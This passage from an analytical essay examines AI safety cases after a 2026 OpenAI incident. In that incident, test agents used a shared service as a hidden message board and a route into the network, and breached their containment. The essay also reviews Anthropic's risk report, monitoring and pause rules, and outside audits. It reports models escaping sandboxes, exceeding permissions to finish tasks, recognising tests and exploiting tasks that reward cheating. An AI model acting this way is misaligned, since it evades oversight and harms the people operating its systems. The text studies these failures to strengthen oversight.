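The missing monitor hardly matters unless the assumption is false, in which case very little supports the goal. The tests were also meant to measure the models' capabilities, yet OpenAI relied on a guess about those capabilities to decide how carefully to run them. It had a good reason to switch off the safeguards that block hacking, since these would have hidden what the models could do. But a monitor that only reads and raises alarms would not have hidden it.

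The missing monitor explains only part of the failure. On 27 June, staff knew that agents were using a shared service as a message board and as a route into the network, and they still let the test continue. A better monitor might only have sent the same people another alert. Goal E needs separate evidence for noticing a problem, deciding to stop, and stopping.

OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the incident is no longer an independent test, because the company used what it learned from it to improve its monitoring. OpenAI also found that adding the instructions and software from its products could cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That is encouraging for customers, but the research model ran without those instructions and software, so that deployment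 needed its own safety argument.

After the incident, OpenAI shut down the research model, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a two-week pause in some training. OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory whenever its more capable models are trained or tested with tools. According to Constantin, one new form of monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost.

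The rule for severe alerts may be the most useful change. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. Staff therefore have to justify continuing, which is where a safety case puts the burden of proof, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop the test.

### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for frontier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability adds complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

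The financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the details. The case must cover three technical subjects:

- **Alignment training.** People and software look for training tasks that reward cheating and repair them. They also track whether the model recognises tests and adapts to them.
- **Containment.** Several layers of security protect the sandbox and the systems around it, and testers keep attacking them. OpenAI stores transcripts of training, tests and internal use in a form that nobody can alter.
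- **Monitoring.** Monitors must catch known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

The first subject matters because training had rewarded some of the behaviour behind the incident. Impossible tasks also contributed. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

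Someone other than the writers then looks for flaws in the argument and separately estimates the risk in a dissent report. The training team must reply to the report. The senior reviewers include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and for any incident, and this counts in performance reviews. If a new finding could invalidate the case, OpenAI must immediately begin a plan to pause every affected run.

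These rules would have helped to different degrees in the summer:

| Rule | Likely effect on the July incident |
|---|---|
| Automatic pause if nobody answers an urgent alert | None on 27 June, because staff answered the alert and chose to continue |
| Pause if a finding undermines the case | Could have stopped the work about six weeks before the breach, since the sightings in late May contradicted the claim that the sandbox was closed |
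| Dissent report | A critic might have asked why the tests had no monitor |
| Individual vetoes | Little, unless a reviewer already doubted the estimate of the model's ability |
| Unalterable transcripts | A more reliable investigation, but no prevention |

The rule about new findings works only if the people who see a warning know which claim it contradicts. On-call staff therefore need a short list of observations that would invalidate the safety case. The guidelines concern training runs, but the breach happened in a test, so a case for a training run should also cover tests of the models it produces.

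A veto lets one reviewer stop a run that a majority would approve, but it doesn't help if all the reviewers make the same mistake. The dissent report could help catch a shared mistake if its author examines the systems and the logs. An author who reads only the safety case could repeat the failure of the Nimrod's reviewers, who signed off a document without comparing it with the aircraft. OpenAI could also record how often dissent reports change a plan, because if they never do, they are probably a formality.

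OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes further changes. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A model must pass a review before staff can use it and another before release. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

The 35-second halt would have made little difference in the summer, when 22 days passed between the June alert and the decision to shut down the tests. Under the new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a serious problem, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both steps take the full time, the agent can keep working for about an hour. An hour is probably soon enough to interrupt an intrusion that develops over days, but too late to stop a payment.

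OpenAI also paused the training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The summer's repairs had evidently not closed every route out, but this time OpenAI stopped work when it discovered the problem.

### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report in August 2026. It has 186 pages and covers February to July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable unreleased model, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) also describes. The section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reads much like a safety case, with definitions, limitations and eight main claims:

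1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe, unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. They are somewhat likely to prevent one from unknown pervasive misalignment.
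7. The analysis of threats is sufficient.
8. The risk from misalignment that somebody deliberately engineers is low.

Claim 7 works as a warrant, because if Anthropic had overlooked a threat, the conclusion could be false even if all the other claims were true. Claim 6 is noticeably weaker than claim 5, so to address the risk from a model that is secretly misaligned everywhere, Anthropic relies mainly on claim 3, that no such model exists.

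Four subclaims support claim 3, based on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. Each concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but Anthropic takes them together to show that it is "very unlikely". This is reasonable if the kinds of evidence are independent, but they may not be. If earlier models could hide their misalignment from similar tests, the evidence from those models and the current test results share a weakness.

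Passing two tests is weaker evidence if the same models can fool both. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and that two tests each miss 30% of misaligned models but always pass sound ones. If the tests are independent, passing both reduces the chance of misalignment to about 2%. If every misaligned model that passes one test also passes the other, the chance falls only to about 7%. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken several tests at once.

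The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This should not count as independent approval, just as RobotCorp could not rely on its coding agent's review of its own code.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, says that Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a missing safeguard. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that filters against bioweapons content had been off for 11 months, during which contractors had 133 million exchanges with the models. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and revised its February verdict on the risk. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was moderately positive, partly because Anthropic had disclosed problems it could have kept quiet.

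Both companies had relied on a safeguard that wasn't running everywhere it was needed. OpenAI staff had not extended the monitors to the tests, and Anthropic's filters were off for one group of users. Tests of how well a safeguard works can't reveal either problem. A company also needs regular evidence that the safeguard is switched on. For example, it could check each route daily by sending a harmless request that the safeguard should catch. Such a check could have found the gap at Anthropic within a day.

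### Why OpenAI paused and Anthropic didn't

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* contrasts the two companies' decisions in August. OpenAI had just learned that its containment had failed, and it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. It paused training to give itself time to strengthen its defences, but only for two weeks and only for reinforcement learning on models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold afterwards.

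Anthropic concluded that no pause was necessary as long as the safeguards in its report were followed. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, though in different circumstances. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in three incidents the models reached the internet because an outside test environment was misconfigured, not because they broke out of a sandbox. In a fourth, British government testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to its models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

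Both decisions fit the rule that work may continue only while a convincing argument supports it, because OpenAI had lost an important part of its argument and Anthropic believed its own still held. The main question is whether people at Anthropic reliably follow the safeguards. The misconfigured tests and missing filters are evidence that they don't, although the filters concern a different risk from misalignment, so I give Anthropic's conclusion less weight than the length of its report might suggest.

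Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier policy included a commitment to pause, linked to capability levels and the safeguards each level required. Under the current policy, much more depends on the judgements made in the risk reports, and therefore on who checks those reports.

### Who checks the developer

OpenAI's senior reviewers know the technology and can see confidential evidence, but they work for the company whose plans they may have to stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI moved safety back into its research organisation in July and later broke up its preparedness team. Safety staff may understand the models better if they work alongside the researchers, but they will find it harder to veto a run if they answer to the people who want it.

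Dissent also depends on how a company treats people who disagree. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, write that their dismissal from OpenAI has left former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Wang co-led the company's safety cases programme, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. They deny acting outside their mandates, but the letter gives only their side, so it isn't enough to judge whether the dismissals were justified. Either way, a dissent report is of little use if its author expects to be punished for writing it. A company should state in advance what the author may say and to whom.

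Someone must also have the authority to accept a risk. On 27 June, on-call staff in effect accepted one for the whole company. Not For Private Gain (2026), which examines whether OpenAI has kept its restructuring promises, argues that OpenAI's controlling nonprofit must be accountable for such decisions. That accountability would be difficult to maintain if the decisions never reach the nonprofit's board.

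Outsiders have less reason to protect the company, but they depend on it for access. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in the OpenAI incident. METR has also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's report, on quite different terms:

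| | Misalignment section | Automated research section |
|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2026 | November 2026 |
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal version of the report | A private version and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's powers | Could veto publication or redact any part | Could redact non-public information |
| Disclosure | The reviewers stated that Anthropic had redacted nothing | METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on it |

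Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had a veto and didn't use it, but the veto is still a problem because readers can't know whether they would have seen a more damaging review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but says that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This published disagreement is good evidence that the review was more than a formality.

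Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews and approve the company's choice of reviewers. But the company still sets the thresholds. It changed its threshold for automated AI research between its two reports, and OpenAI was rewriting its own framework as Astra approached the critical level. There can be good reasons for such changes, since most of OpenAI's framework dated from 2023, but an auditor should still report whether the model would have passed under the old threshold.

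Outside audits may become more common. Korbak and colleagues report that on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly committed the company to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They worry that OpenAI may use their dismissals as a reason to give auditors much narrower access. The commitment is voluntary, and access does not guarantee evaluators the right to publish. OpenAI has also backed two California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

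Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that audited safety cases can control the pace of AI development. Westover objects that blocking dangerous deployments may come too late and does not address other dangers, such as the theft of research. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by requiring an argument before training continues. Westover also argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so companies under commercial pressure would get weak arguments approved. This objection is harder to answer, and OpenAI partly concedes it by describing full safety cases as an aspiration. The September pause shows that a company will sometimes stop when its own evidence counts against continuing, but an outside auditor forcing a company to stop would be a much stronger test.

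### What a company using an agent can copy

Westover's second objection applies less to the refund shop, which can limit its losses with a gate and measure its agent's errors directly. The shop can also copy several of the laboratories' practices cheaply. A customer-service employee could write the dissent report, and would probably notice that the safety case ignores customers whose valid requests the agent refuses. Someone who isn't responsible for the project's savings should have a veto. Each morning, staff could send a forbidden test refund through every payment route to confirm that the gate refuses it.

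An automatic pause suits the shop even better than it suits OpenAI, because most refunds can wait until morning. If nobody answers an urgent alert within 30 minutes, the gate can stop all payments. But a faulty agent could reach the £15,000 daily cap within those 30 minutes, so the shop also needs an hourly limit. With a limit of £1,500 in any 60 minutes, the shop could lose at most £1,500 between the alert and the pause. Normal refunds average about £475 an hour, so this limit leaves some room for busy periods.

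The shop can't copy the work on training or run monitors that need access to the inside of a model it rents, and it may not see the model's full reasoning. A round-the-clock response team would cost more than it saved. The shop also doesn't need an auditor who specialises in frontier models, since its outside accountants can check the evidence for goal D.

A laboratory's risk report can't replace the shop's own safety case. Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk is low doesn't show how often its model would refund a vase that the customer broke. The incidents in the report are more relevant to the shop. If a supplier discloses that its models sometimes exceed their permissions to finish a task, the shop should check again that no payment can bypass the gate.
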